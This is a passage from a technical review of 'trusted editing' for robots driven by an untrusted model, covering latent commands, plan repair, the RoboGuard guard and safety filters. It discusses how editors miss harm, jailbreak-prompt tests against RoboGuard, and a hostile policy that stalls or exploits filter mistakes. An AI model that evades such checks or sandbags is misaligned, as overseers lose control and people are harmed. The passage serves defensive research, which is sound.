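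One advantage of adding the remainder is that an unedited command reaches the controller exactly as the planner sent it, whereas dropping the remainder changes every command, including harmless ones. A designer could choose by task, keeping the remainder where a motion filter or a weak motor already limits the possible damage.

A language-only design has no vector, so it has no remainder. The controller fills in the speed, force and path from its own training, and the editor doesn't check those either. This is less worrying if people trust the controller not to cause harm deliberately, for example because they trained it separately on ordinary demonstrations.

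### When the missing content matters

Losing part of a vector does no damage if the receiving network never used that part. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether language models that pass each other KV caches use the content they receive. Besides comparing answers with and without a cache, they gave the receiver the cache from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the specific content matters.

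The cache's contents mattered when only the sender had the necessary facts. In one test, the sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a code word, and the receiver had to match one code word to its name. Qwen3-8B was right every time with the correct cache, but only 23% to 25% of the time with a cache of the same form that didn't contain the answer. In standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, swapping caches made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models' scores. The researchers showed statistically that the effect was smaller than 2.8 percentage points, the gain that the system's developers had reported.

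On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using the wrong question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seemed to need a well-formed cache, but not the one for the question at hand. Someone who only compared results with and without messages would have attributed the gain to the messages' content. The result also depends on the system. When the receiver needed the sender's facts, a method that passes on about a third of the cache's layers gained only 7 to 11 points from the correct cache, and another method showed no detectable gain.

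Cheng and colleagues don't compare vectors with text, so their results don't conflict with those of Brito and Baquero, who found an advantage for shared memory in a system where each specialist held evidence that the coordinator lacked. Robot engineers could use Cheng and colleagues' method by swapping latent commands between runs. If the robot behaves the same after a swap, the commands contain nothing important that the words replacing them would need to preserve.

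Cercola and colleagues measured something similar for robots. They define a plan's *redundancy* as

redundancy = 1 − *H* ÷ ln *m*

where *m* is the number of options and *H* is the uncertainty about the right one that remains for a program that sees what the controller sees. With two equally likely bowls and no clue in the scene, *H* is ln 2 and the redundancy is 0. If the scene lets the program predict the bowl with 90% confidence, and it is right that often, the redundancy is about 0.53. In a simulated household task, the researchers changed only the demonstrations, so that redundancy fell from 0.47 to 0. The effect of opposite commands on the robot's choice rose from 0.19 to 0.65.

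When the scene already determines what the controller will do, replacing the vector with words loses little, but editing those words also has little effect. If a robot has always put knives in the same drawer, it may put the next one there even after an editor tells it to leave the knife on the counter. Training on scenes where either choice is possible makes the controller depend more on the command, but then any detail missing from the words can also affect what it does. Adding a plan also lowered the share of successful grasps in this test by about 27 percentage points.

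### Leaving the vector alone

A motion-only design avoids translation losses, and safety filters already edit motion to prevent collisions. But movements reveal little about their purpose until late. Cercola and colleagues trained a program to infer from an action chunk which of the two cubes the robot was meant to take. Its accuracy in three tests was 57%, 57% and 49%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the action chunks did not reliably make the robot follow requests more often, while adjusting the plan latent raised the share of trials that followed the request from 48% to 94%. An editor that sees only motion could stop an arm from hitting a vase, but it might not know whether the arm was reaching for vitamins or sleeping pills until the hand was almost there.

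Engineers could use language for the goal and a filter for the motion. The untrusted planner would write "bring the vitamins", the editor would check the object and the destination, and a filter would limit speed and distance on the way. A written command can last for seconds, so writing time matters less, and the filter can react to changes between commands. Neither the editor nor the filter checks details such as how hard the hand squeezes the bottle, so the controller has to be trustworthy with those. A robot like Figure's original Helix would first need a new controller trained to take commands in words.

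## Editing long plans whose reasons are not given

Unlike a plan held as a latent vector, an opaque plan has steps that an editor can read, but the editor can't see how they depend on each other. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have studied how hard it is to check and change such plans.

### Steps, preconditions and effects

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, use a simple definition of a plan. They describe the world by a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and *effects*, the conditions that it makes true or false. If *S* is the set of true conditions, an action changes it to

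*S*′ = (*S* ∪ conditions made true) − conditions made false

A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves a problem if each action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the final state satisfies the goal.

A program checks that a plan reaches its goal by working through the steps and updating the list of conditions, which takes 60 updates for a 60-step plan. Checking that the plan does no harm is a separate task, because a plan can reach its goal and still break something along the way. If engineers have written the harm as a condition, the program can look for it in every state during the same pass. Changing the plan is usually harder than either check, because the editor has to find steps that work.

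### The freezer that stays unplugged

Suppose a robot has to clean the floor of a room and then leave. The room has one socket, and a freezer is using it. The untrusted model proposes four steps, all of which require the robot to be in the room:

| Step | Other preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug the freezer | Freezer plugged in | Socket free | Freezer plugged in |
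| Plug in the vacuum cleaner | Socket free | Vacuum plugged in | Socket free |
| Clean the floor | Vacuum plugged in | Floor clean | – |
| Leave | – | Robot outside | Robot in the room |

The plan reaches its goal of a clean floor with the robot outside, but the food thaws because the robot never plugs the freezer back in. An editor that looks for a harmful step would miss this problem, because no step is suspicious when people often unplug one appliance to use another.

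Deleting "unplug the freezer" protects the food, but the socket is never free, so the robot can't plug in the vacuum cleaner and the floor stays dirty. A better edit keeps all four steps and has the robot unplug the vacuum cleaner and then plug in the freezer before it leaves. With those two actions and the original four to choose from, there are 540 ways to insert two steps into the plan, and exactly one gives a clean floor, an absent robot and a working freezer. Once someone has added "freezer plugged in" to the goal, a computer can find this edit almost instantly by trying all 540, but it is hard to know that the goal should include it.

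An editor could find the missing condition by comparing the room before and after the plan. Four things have changed: the floor is clean, the robot is outside, the vacuum cleaner is plugged in and the freezer isn't. The user asked for only the first two. Even a weak language model has probably learned that a freezer needs power, so it could flag the last change.

This comparison depends on how engineers describe the actions. If the robot's software lists the first step as "free a socket" without mentioning the freezer, the comparison won't reveal the problem. It also misses temporary harm, such as when the robot unplugs the freezer for a day and then plugs it back in. A rule that the freezer must never lose power would prevent that, but it would also forbid the repaired plan, in which the freezer is off for only a few minutes.

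### Keeping as much of the plan as possible

Computer scientists classify problems by how the solving time grows with the size of the problem. The solving time of a *polynomial* problem grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. They believe *PSPACE-complete* problems are harder still. Planning, as defined above, is PSPACE-complete in general, though restricting the permitted actions can make it easier.

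Nebel and Koehler compared planning from scratch with changing an old plan. In their version of the problem, the editor receives a plan that solved one problem and a new problem with the same actions but a different start or goal. It must decide whether some plan for the new problem keeps at least *k* steps of the old one. They proved that:

- In the worst case, this is never easier than planning from scratch, whatever restrictions apply to the actions.
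- If planning from scratch is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, changing the plan is in the same class.
- For some restricted kinds of problem, planning from scratch is polynomial but changing the plan is NP-complete.
- The previous result holds even if the start stays the same and the goal changes by a single condition.

The freezer repair has this last form, because the start stays the same and the goal gains one condition. With *k* = 4, the editor has to keep every original step. The example is too small to be difficult, but the theorem shows that a one-condition change doesn't guarantee an easy repair.

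The results in the last two points apply when the editor may delete old steps and add new ones. Nebel and Koehler couldn't find a case of this kind where the editor may also reorder the old steps, but they didn't prove that none exists. Repair isn't guaranteed to be quick even if the editor may discard any amount of the old plan. If planning from scratch is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in that class), so is adapting a plan made for a nearly identical problem.

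The extra difficulty comes from having to keep as many of the old steps as possible. Nebel and Koehler therefore recommend doing so only when the steps are valuable in themselves, not to save computing time. In trusted editing the steps are valuable in themselves because they contain the untrusted model's skill.

### Matching steps to permitted tasks

An editor can also compare a plan with approved procedures. In *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, engineers list high-level tasks and the permitted ways to break each into smaller tasks and eventually single actions. For "vacuum a room with one socket", the only permitted way might be to unplug the appliance using the socket, vacuum, and plug the appliance back in. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) defines plan verification as deciding whether the given tasks can be broken down and ordered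 to match a given sequence of actions.

The freezer plan fails this test because it matches no permitted procedure. The test catches the missing step without anyone having to describe thawed food. But it also rejects every good plan that the engineers didn't foresee, and such plans may be the main reason for using a stronger model.

The check can also be slow. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that the check is NP-complete, even when the editor already knows that the robot can carry out the sequence. This remains true if the actions have no preconditions or effects, no task contains itself, the procedures don't fix the order of their steps, and tasks are broken down through at most two levels.

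The hard part is working out which task each action belongs to. A robot might open a cupboard to put away dishes or to fetch medicine. If each of 60 actions could belong to either of two tasks, there are 2^60 possible assignments, more than a billion billion. A well-designed program can avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast in every case.

Behnke and colleagues also identify an exception. If every procedure lists its parts in a fixed order, the check is polynomial, because it amounts to parsing a sentence with a simple kind of grammar. Engineers can therefore make verification fast by writing fixed-order procedures, but the robot then can't mix tasks, for example by wiping the table while the kettle boils.

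### Worst-case results and weaker editors

These theorems apply to every editor, however capable. If no fast method exists for a problem, the untrusted model doesn't have one either. The results therefore don't show that a weak editor is at a particular disadvantage, or that ordinary household plans are hard to repair. Nebel and Koehler mention an earlier analysis in which adapting a plan from a similar problem was faster on average than planning from scratch, though they consider its assumptions unrealistic.

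Small repairs are also much easier to find than large ones. With 20 possible actions, there are 756,400 ways to insert two steps into a 60-step plan, and a program could test all of them. For ten new steps, the number is about 4 × 10^24. An editor could search for small repairs and reject the plan if it finds none. As long as the editor can check plans reliably, a failed search makes the robot less useful but not less safe.

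The theorems show that an editor can still have to do some planning even when it is given a nearly correct plan. In the freezer example, the editor needed a little planning ability to add the last two steps. If a plan needs ten new steps that interact with the old ones, a weak editor may recognise the danger but be unable to fix it.

### Plan repair and plan stability

Plan adaptation has done better in experiments than in the worst case. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argue that a new plan should stay close to the old one, a property they call *stability*. They found that a program that adapts the existing plan produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch, and could produce them more efficiently. This doesn't contradict Nebel and Koehler's theorems, because a program can keep many steps of a typical plan without guaranteeing that it keeps as many as possible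 in every case.

A simple measure of the distance between two plans is the number of steps that appear in only one of them. The repaired freezer plan is at a distance of 2 from the original. A new plan to fetch a broom, sweep the floor and leave is at a distance of 5, because it drops three old steps and adds two new ones. The broom plan is safe and shorter than the repaired one, so the smallest edit isn't always the best. The measure also ignores order, so a plan to light the hob and then clear away the paper towels is at a distance of 0 from a plan to clear them away first.

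Stability helps people who have already checked the old plan, because they have less to recheck. But most research on plan repair starts from a plan that was sound until something changed. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes plans that fail because outside events or other agents have made a step's preconditions false. In trusted editing, the original plan is itself suspect, and staying close to it may preserve an unnoticed harm.

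### Repairing plans written by language models

In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can rewrite part of a plan without changing the rest. They compared an ordinary language model, which writes from left to right, with a diffusion language model, which can fill in many words of a gap at once. Each model had eight billion parameters and was given the plan before and after the gap.

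On travel and scheduling problems, without special training, the diffusion model produced a valid repair in 53.7% of cases and the ordinary model in 27.0%. When they wrote whole plans, the diffusion model's were valid in 33.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 48.6%. This is encouraging for trusted editing, because the weaker planner was better at repair. But the diffusion model's advantage in repair came mostly from trip planning, and the researchers had made the gaps by blanking out parts of correct plans, so the models were given the exact location of each repair.

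The diffusion model had no such advantage on simulated household tasks. The researchers trained both models for these tasks and had them repair real failed plans, with a judge that had access to a correct plan marking what to change and explaining why. Even with this help, the diffusion model's repairs succeeded in only 28.4% of cases and the ordinary model's in 27.7%.

Finding the faulty part was harder without a correct plan to consult, because a plan can fail at one step due to a mistake in another. Kumar and colleagues had another language model choose the faulty part from a record of what happened when the plan ran. Across the household tasks and a crafting game, this lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points for the diffusion model and 8.6 for the ordinary one. An editor that checks a plan before the robot starts has no such record, and in the freezer example nothing would fail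 while the robot was working. The study also restarted each repaired plan from the original situation, which isn't possible once food has thawed. It counted failed tasks and did not measure harm.

*GNNVerifier* (2026) describes a separate checker for plans written by language models. It treats a plan as a graph and uses a neural network to score the whole plan, its steps and the links between them. The network learns from correct plans that a program has altered, and the checker's feedback helped a language model correct its plans. Scoring the links suits plans given without reasons better than scoring steps alone, since a fault may lie in how two harmless steps fit together. However, the checker doesn't use information from carrying out the plan, so it can't detect when the plan's assumptions don't match the world.

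### RoboGuard, a guard that writes its own rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard for robots whose plans come from a language model. Their system, RoboGuard, turns general rules such as "do not harm others" into precise rules for the robot's current surroundings:

1. A trusted language model receives the general rules, a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the places and objects that the robot knows about. It never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't influence it that way.
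2. The trusted model reasons step by step about each rule and writes the result in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events.
3. A conventional program turns these statements into a simple state machine and runs the proposed plan through it.
4. If the plan ends in an accepted state, the robot may carry it out.

If a hazardous area is in region 1, the rule might be

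always(not go to region 1)

A rule for the freezer could be

always(unplug freezer → eventually plug in freezer)

The state machine for the freezer rule needs only two states, "nothing to restore" and "freezer to restore". Unplugging the freezer moves the machine to the second state, and plugging the freezer back in returns the machine to the first. The four-step plan ends in the second state, so it fails. Temporal logic can therefore express a rule about a missing step. But this rule sets no deadline, so a plan that leaves the freezer off all day would pass if it plugged the freezer in at the end.

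Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the proposed plan as closely as the safety rules allow, but the algorithm they print returns either the whole plan or, if the plan fails, only the safety rules. It has no step that keeps the safe part of a failed plan or adds the two actions that the freezer needs. A robot that does nothing satisfies both of the rules above. RoboGuard is therefore closer to blocking or replacing a plan than to editing it.

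The researchers tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit, entering a dangerous area or driving into a person. For the results below, they used prompts designed to make the planner ignore its own safety training:

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks, simulation | 92.3% carried out | 2.3% carried out |
| Harmful tasks, real robot | 100% carried out | 0% carried out |
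| Safe tasks, simulation | 100% completed | 100% completed |
| Safe tasks, real robot | 100% completed | 100% completed |

The rate in simulation rose to 5.2% with prompts that took full account of how the guard worked. In simulated offices, 4.3% of harmful tasks got past the full guard, compared with 12.8% when the trusted model wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step.

The result for safe tasks is less informative than it looks because there were only ten in each setting, mostly simple requests such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit. A guard that spoiled a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten on the real robot. The tests also don't measure how much useful work RoboGuard could preserve from a partly harmful plan. Because the planner and the trusted model both used GPT-4o, the tests provide little evidence about whether a weaker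 model could do the guard's job.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard enforces the rules it has written, whatever the planner proposes. Its failures came from rules that the trusted model didn't write or got wrong. Some of these rules were complicated, for example because they involved the order of events. Others required subtle knowledge, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. A rule about a freezer would be difficult in both ways. The map must also be accurate, because the trusted model can't write a rule about a freezer that the map leaves out.

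### Requiring stated subgoals

An engineer could require the untrusted model to name the subgoal that each step serves, which makes a plan easier to divide and repair. Kumar and colleagues compared plans that had explicit markers around every subgoal and step with plans in numbered prose. In household tasks, the diffusion model repaired 28.4% of the failed plans with markers and 21.3% of the failed prose plans, compared with 15.5% and 5.0% in the crafting game. Different sets of plans failed in the two formats, so the comparison isn't exact. The prose plans also succeeded more often before any repair, so markers may make plans easier to repair but worse initially.

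Subgoals also help with verification if they are specific enough. Behnke and colleagues show that checking a plan can be hard even when the editor knows how it was broken down. If the plan leaves some of the order open and several steps have the same name, matching the steps to the breakdown is still NP-complete. With a unique label on every step, the editor would know which "open the cupboard" belongs to which task.

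A stated reason can be true and still leave out the harm. The untrusted model could correctly explain that it unplugs the freezer "to free a socket". An editor could test this explanation by removing the step and checking whether the rest of the plan still works. The step would pass, because the robot can't vacuum without that socket. This test is good at finding needless steps, such as a detour through a bedroom, but it can't show that a needed step is missing.

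The editor would need more than reasons. It could require the untrusted model to list everything that will be different when the plan ends, and then check the list against the effects of the steps. This repeats the before-and-after comparison, so it also depends on a complete description of the actions.

### Approving a few steps at a time

The editor could instead approve only the next few steps, let the robot carry them out, and look at the result before approving more. With 99% accuracy per step, the editor would predict five steps in a row correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 55% for all 60. New sensor readings then correct its picture of the room before the next decision.

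One of Ravichandran and colleagues' tests shows the benefit. They told the robot to find a person and drive into them, but its map contained no people at first. RoboGuard let the robot explore, which was harmless. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard generated a new rule and prevented the collision. If RoboGuard had checked the whole plan only at the start, there would have been no person on the map to protect.

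Checking the freezer plan in short stages can make things worse. The editor might approve unplugging the freezer and plugging in the vacuum cleaner, then approve cleaning, then approve leaving. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but by the last one the editor may no longer be considering the unplugged freezer.

A possible remedy comes from Black-Box Simplex, the architecture that checks a plan instead of its planner. The editor approves a step only if it has stored a safe way to finish from the resulting state. After the robot unplugs the freezer, the safe ending is to plug it back in. After the robot plugs in the vacuum cleaner, the safe ending is to unplug that and then plug in the freezer. If the robot leaves, it can no longer do either, so the editor refuses that step. This second ending consists of the two steps missing from the plan, so the editor can insert them and then let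 the robot leave.

The editor can work without the untrusted model's reasons for its steps, but its definition of a safe ending must include a working freezer. It also needs a policy for actions that nobody can undo, such as cutting a pipe during a repair. The robot can't do the job if the editor forbids all such actions, but the editor needs strong evidence that someone can finish the work safely before it allows one.

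Harm that builds up slowly can still go unnoticed when an editor approves a plan a few steps at a time. A 60-step plan approved five steps at a time needs 12 approvals. If the robot unplugs a freezer at the start and each group of steps takes half an hour, the freezer could be off for six hours, even though the robot could have plugged it back in at any point. The editor therefore has to track how long the freezer has been off, as well as whether the robot can still restore its power.

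## What editing costs in safety and usefulness

Many of the editors described so far made a robot safer but worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss is avoidable in principle. With a perfect filter, which makes every unsafe action safe and changes nothing else, a policy can do as well as the best safe policy. However, the proof relies on conditions that an untrusted model may not meet.

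### Why a perfect filter need not reduce performance

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it, and the policy receives a reward for whatever the robot then does. If the robot starts in the safe set, they prove that:

- The robot never leaves the safe set, whatever the policy proposes.
- Learning methods that are sure to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converge in the filtered one.
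- A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much, when it runs through the same filter, as the best policy that never enters the failure set.

The proof of the last claim is short. Let *J*(*s*) be the highest total reward that a policy can expect from state *s*, where each later step counts for slightly less, by a factor *γ* below 1. If *r* is the reward for one step, then in the filtered environment

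*J*(*s*) = the maximum, over all proposals *a*, of *r*(*s*, *F*(*s*, *a*)) + *γ* × expected *J*(next state)

For a policy that has no filter and must choose safe actions itself,

*J*(*s*) = the maximum, over all safe actions *a*, of *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × expected *J*(next state)

A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output any safe action because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same actions, and the two equations are identical. An equation of this form has only one solution when *γ* is below 1, so the best possible reward is the same in both cases.

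The earlier robot, with a vase between it and a cup, might get 10 points for reaching the cup by knocking over the vase, 8 for going round the vase and none for standing still. If its policy was trained without the filter, the filter may keep stopping the robot, which then gets nothing. A policy trained with the filter learns to go round the vase and gets 8 points, so the robot is 80% as useful as it would be unfiltered. No editor that protects the vase can raise that figure, because 8 points is the most any safe policy can get.

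Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, a car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall. They couldn't compute a perfect filter for these tasks, so they trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates safety. They tested two filters. The first relied on the network's estimate. The second simulated each proposal, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the proposal if the car could reach a safe stop.

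Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two learning methods that had no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned rewards at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle, the simulating filter led to the highest reward and fastest learning, probably because the car spent no time on crashes. These results are good, but they depend on a machine that can always stop safely and a filter that can try out actions in a simulator, and a humanoid in a kitchen has neither advantage.

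### Unlisted harms and imperfect filters

The "best safe policy" in the theorem is only the best one that avoids the listed failures. If pouring boiling water over someone isn't on the list and earns more reward, training will favour it.

The wording of the list matters too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained robot dogs for a game in which each player tries to reach the other's end of a small field. When two robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other is at fault. This rule makes sense in a game, but in a home it would put a running child at fault for colliding with a robot that had stepped in front of them.

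The theorem also requires a perfect filter. A filter that forbids some safe actions lowers the reward that a policy can reach, and one that misjudges danger can be worse than no filter. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports the second problem in robots that handle soft objects. A filter trained in advance and then left unchanged reduced the share of safe runs from 57.8% to 18.2% in one task and from 45.5% to 27.3% in another. A version that kept adapting to the policy and its surroundings made both tasks safer. Adaptation is less attractive with an untrusted model, because the model's own behaviour would shape the filter that guards against it.

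### Edits that lead to unfamiliar states

Untrusted models are most likely to break the condition that the policy must have trained with the filter. VLA models learn from demonstrations in which people usually do a task by the direct route. If a filter pushes the robot's hand to one side of an obstacle, the hand may end up somewhere that no demonstration covered. Although the edit was safe, the model has not learned how to continue from there.

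In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on a real robot arm and tested a remedy called InteR-VLA. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every trial an obstacle blocked the direct path. The filter was a control barrier function that kept the hand away from the obstacle.

The researchers trained two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. The first 50 always showed the direct path. The other 150 came from one of three sets:

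- more direct paths, with obstacles in view but out of the way
- varied paths, such as curves and detours to the left or right, with no obstacle
- avoidance paths, which went over or around an obstacle in the way

The table shows the share of 20 trials in which the robot completed the task:

| Model and task | Direct paths, no filter | Direct paths, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance paths, filter |
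|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter, even when it completed the task, and never hit it with the filter. But π0.5 trained only on direct demonstrations kept just 11% of its original success on the drawer once filtered. The same filter allowed 90% success after better training, so the filter's strictness can't explain the drop. With 20 trials per figure, the difference between 65% and 75% means little, but the difference between 5% and 65% is far too large to be chance.

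The remedy needs fairly few extra demonstrations. With 50 instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task in 50% to 60% of trials. The remedy also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 direct ones with the drawer, π0.5 closed the drawer in 65% of trials. But the demonstrations couldn't replace the filter. Removing it from the sponge task reduced the share of collision-free trials to 80% for the varied paths and 65% for the avoidance paths. When the obstacles were unfamiliar, those shares fell to 50% and 35%.

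InteR-VLA never runs the filter during training, so a developer could prepare a model for editors that other people add later. A user who can't retrain the model has to choose edits that disturb it less. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) keep the robot on its intended path and change only its speed. Their policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the robot doesn't put the policy in an unfamiliar situation.

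In three simulated tasks with an object moving across the table, the unfiltered robot succeeded in 91% of trials on average. A barrier function that could change the robot's path reduced this to 4%, while braking along the path kept it at 69% to 72%. Success was also 70% with the braking turned off, so most of the remaining loss came from the way this system plans its movements. Braking works when the obstacle moves away, but in Huang and colleagues' trials the obstacle stayed put, so a robot that could only brake would have waited in front of it.

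### Policies that learn to work with their filter

Wu and colleagues first trained a filter to keep a robot dog safe against an opponent that tried to make it fail. They then trained the game policy from the start with every action passing through this filter. The policy received no description of the filter and no penalty for triggering it. It learned from the results which tactics the filter would interrupt, which Wu and colleagues describe as learning to cooperate with the filter.

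For comparison, they added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. The table shows the results of a simulated game in which one robot attacks and the other defends:

| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a game at each violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
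| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Training with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding a filter after training made three of the four policies safer, but three of the four lost many of their wins. The method in the first row lost about a third of its wins and became no safer, although its results varied widely between training runs. In a second game, where both robots had the same role, adding a filter raised safety by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed the win rate by at most 7.4 points. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of those games and was safe in 90.0%. A safety violation loses the game immediately, so the win rate partly measures safety. However, a policy trained without the filter often repeats a blocked action, which wastes time that the opponent can use.

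The robot also played against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. The policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven attacks and seven defences, while the best policy without a filter succeeded in five attacks and six defences. These are too few games to support firm conclusions, but the person used tactics that had not appeared in the robot's training.

Training through the filter isn't always necessary. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had a simulated drone follow a figure of eight that went slightly beyond its permitted area. The highest possible score was 250:

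| Training method | Score without filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| No filter, penalty for crossing limits | 222.2 | 210.3 |
| Filter, penalty for needing correction | 31.2 | 214.1 |

Penalties alone brought most of the improvement, so a developer who knows the safety limits can prepare a policy for a filter without running the filter during training. In the last row, the policy trained with a filter came to depend on it and flew very badly once the researchers removed it. If an untrusted model has been trained this way, a fault in its filter could make it behave much worse than it would have without such training.

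### A policy that does not pursue the task

The safety part of the theorem covers every policy, including a hostile one, but the performance part covers only a policy that is close to optimal at the task. The performance part shows that a policy can be safe and still do the task well, but it doesn't ensure that a hostile policy will behave that way. In the vase example, a hostile policy can stand still forever or bring the wrong cup, and a perfect filter will pass every one of those actions.

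The theorem does not protect against harms that are missing from the failure set. Users would soon notice if a robot never did anything, but they would find it harder to notice if it did its job well and occasionally caused one of these harms.

Training with an imperfect filter can also teach a policy to exploit the filter's mistakes, even without bad intent. If the filter mistakes a dangerous shortcut for a safe one, the policy earns more reward by taking it and learns to do so. The filter then intervenes less often, which looks like cooperation, so engineers should measure harm directly instead of counting interventions. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes perfect filters, and they leave open what can be guaranteed when the filter makes mistakes.

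### Missed harm

If an editor catches a share *d* of harmful proposals, and a share *c* of its replacements are safe, the share of harmful proposals that still end in harm is

1 − *dc*

If *d* and *c* are both 0.95 (invented values), about 10% remain. If *c* is 0.60 instead, 43% remain, and even perfect detection (*d* = 1) would reduce that only to 40%. A *c* of 0.60 is realistic, given the 61% that Bolla measured with small errors in object positions.

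The formula leaves out the harm an editor causes when it replaces safe actions with harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are harmful, and the editor flags 95% of these and 5% of the safe ones, which is 495 safe proposals. If 95% of all replacements are safe, about 10 of the harmful proposals still lead to harm and the false alarms add about 25 harmful actions, for a total of about 35 instead of 100. If only 60% of replacements are safe, those numbers rise to 43 and 198, for a total of 241, more than twice as many harmful actions as without an editor.

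That calculation is pessimistic, because a random replacement is less likely to do damage when nothing dangerous is nearby. But it shows how a filter can make a robot less safe, as happened with the soft objects. When harm is rare, an editor with poor replacements should intervene only if it is very sure the original action is harmful, or use a fallback that is nearly always safe.

### Needless edits, delay and lost skill

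Small error rates add up over a long task. If an editor has a 1% chance of making a needless edit at each step, the chance that it leaves a 61-step task untouched is

0.99^61 = 54%

Helix 02's dishwasher run had 61 actions and 48,000 sets of joint targets. To leave 54% of such runs untouched, an editor of joint targets could make a needless edit only once in about 78,000 sets. However, a needless change to one set lasts five milliseconds, and the policy can usually correct for it. A needless change to one action may spoil everything after it. Needless edits may also lead users to switch an editor off, as Auto GCAS's designers feared.

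A filter can raise a robot's success rate and still slow it down. In *SAFTER* (2026), a filter for mobile robots led to more successful runs in unfamiliar surroundings, but those runs generally took longer than with filters that consider only the current state, even though the paths were of similar length. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping isn't useful. In that design, a robot that can't find a safe action first stops, then backs up to a state where it had one, looks for new proposals, and finally calls a person.

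A safe stop also leaves the task unfinished. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to stop while carrying a mug. To put the mug down, the robot needs a suitable surface and a clear way to reach it. It then has to check whether it can still finish the job.

Editing also loses some of the untrusted model's skill. When the editor substitutes its own action, the robot is no more capable at that moment than the editor. A small edit can have the same effect if it leaves the untrusted model in a state it can't handle. The loss is disproportionately large for the share of steps edited, because editors intervene most in crowded or delicate situations, where the untrusted model's greater skill matters most.

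A lower success rate doesn't always make a robot less useful, though. In Bolla's longer tasks, the filter lowered task success by five points, but the share of runs that were both successful and safe rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. For someone who values a completed task only if it was done safely, the filter made the robot more useful.

### The main loss for each kind of output

The main loss from editing continuous controls depends on the kind of harm. When engineers can describe the harm exactly, as with hitting an obstacle on a table, a filter can prevent nearly all of it, and most of the loss is in the skill of a policy that wasn't prepared for edits. When the harm depends on contact, as when the robot might push over a cup, missed harm matters more, because the editor may detect the danger and still choose a bad edit. Delay can make either problem worse.

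With latent commands, designers can partly choose which loss to accept. If they replace the vector with words, they lose any skill the words can't express, as happened in Brito and Baquero's teams of language models. If they pass the vector on unread, they keep the skill but miss any harm that shows in the robot's movement only when it is too late to stop. Erasing part of the vector can cause both losses, because it may remove useful content that overlaps with the harmful content and still leave some of the harmful content in place.

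When a plan is opaque, the most serious risk is that the editor misses harm. Each step may be harmless even though the whole plan leaves a freezer unplugged. If the editor finds the problem but can't repair the plan, the robot loses the benefit of the stronger model's skill. A weak editor could still write its own plan to sweep the floor, but it has to refuse a job that only the stronger model can plan. Delay matters less than either of these problems, at least before the robot starts.
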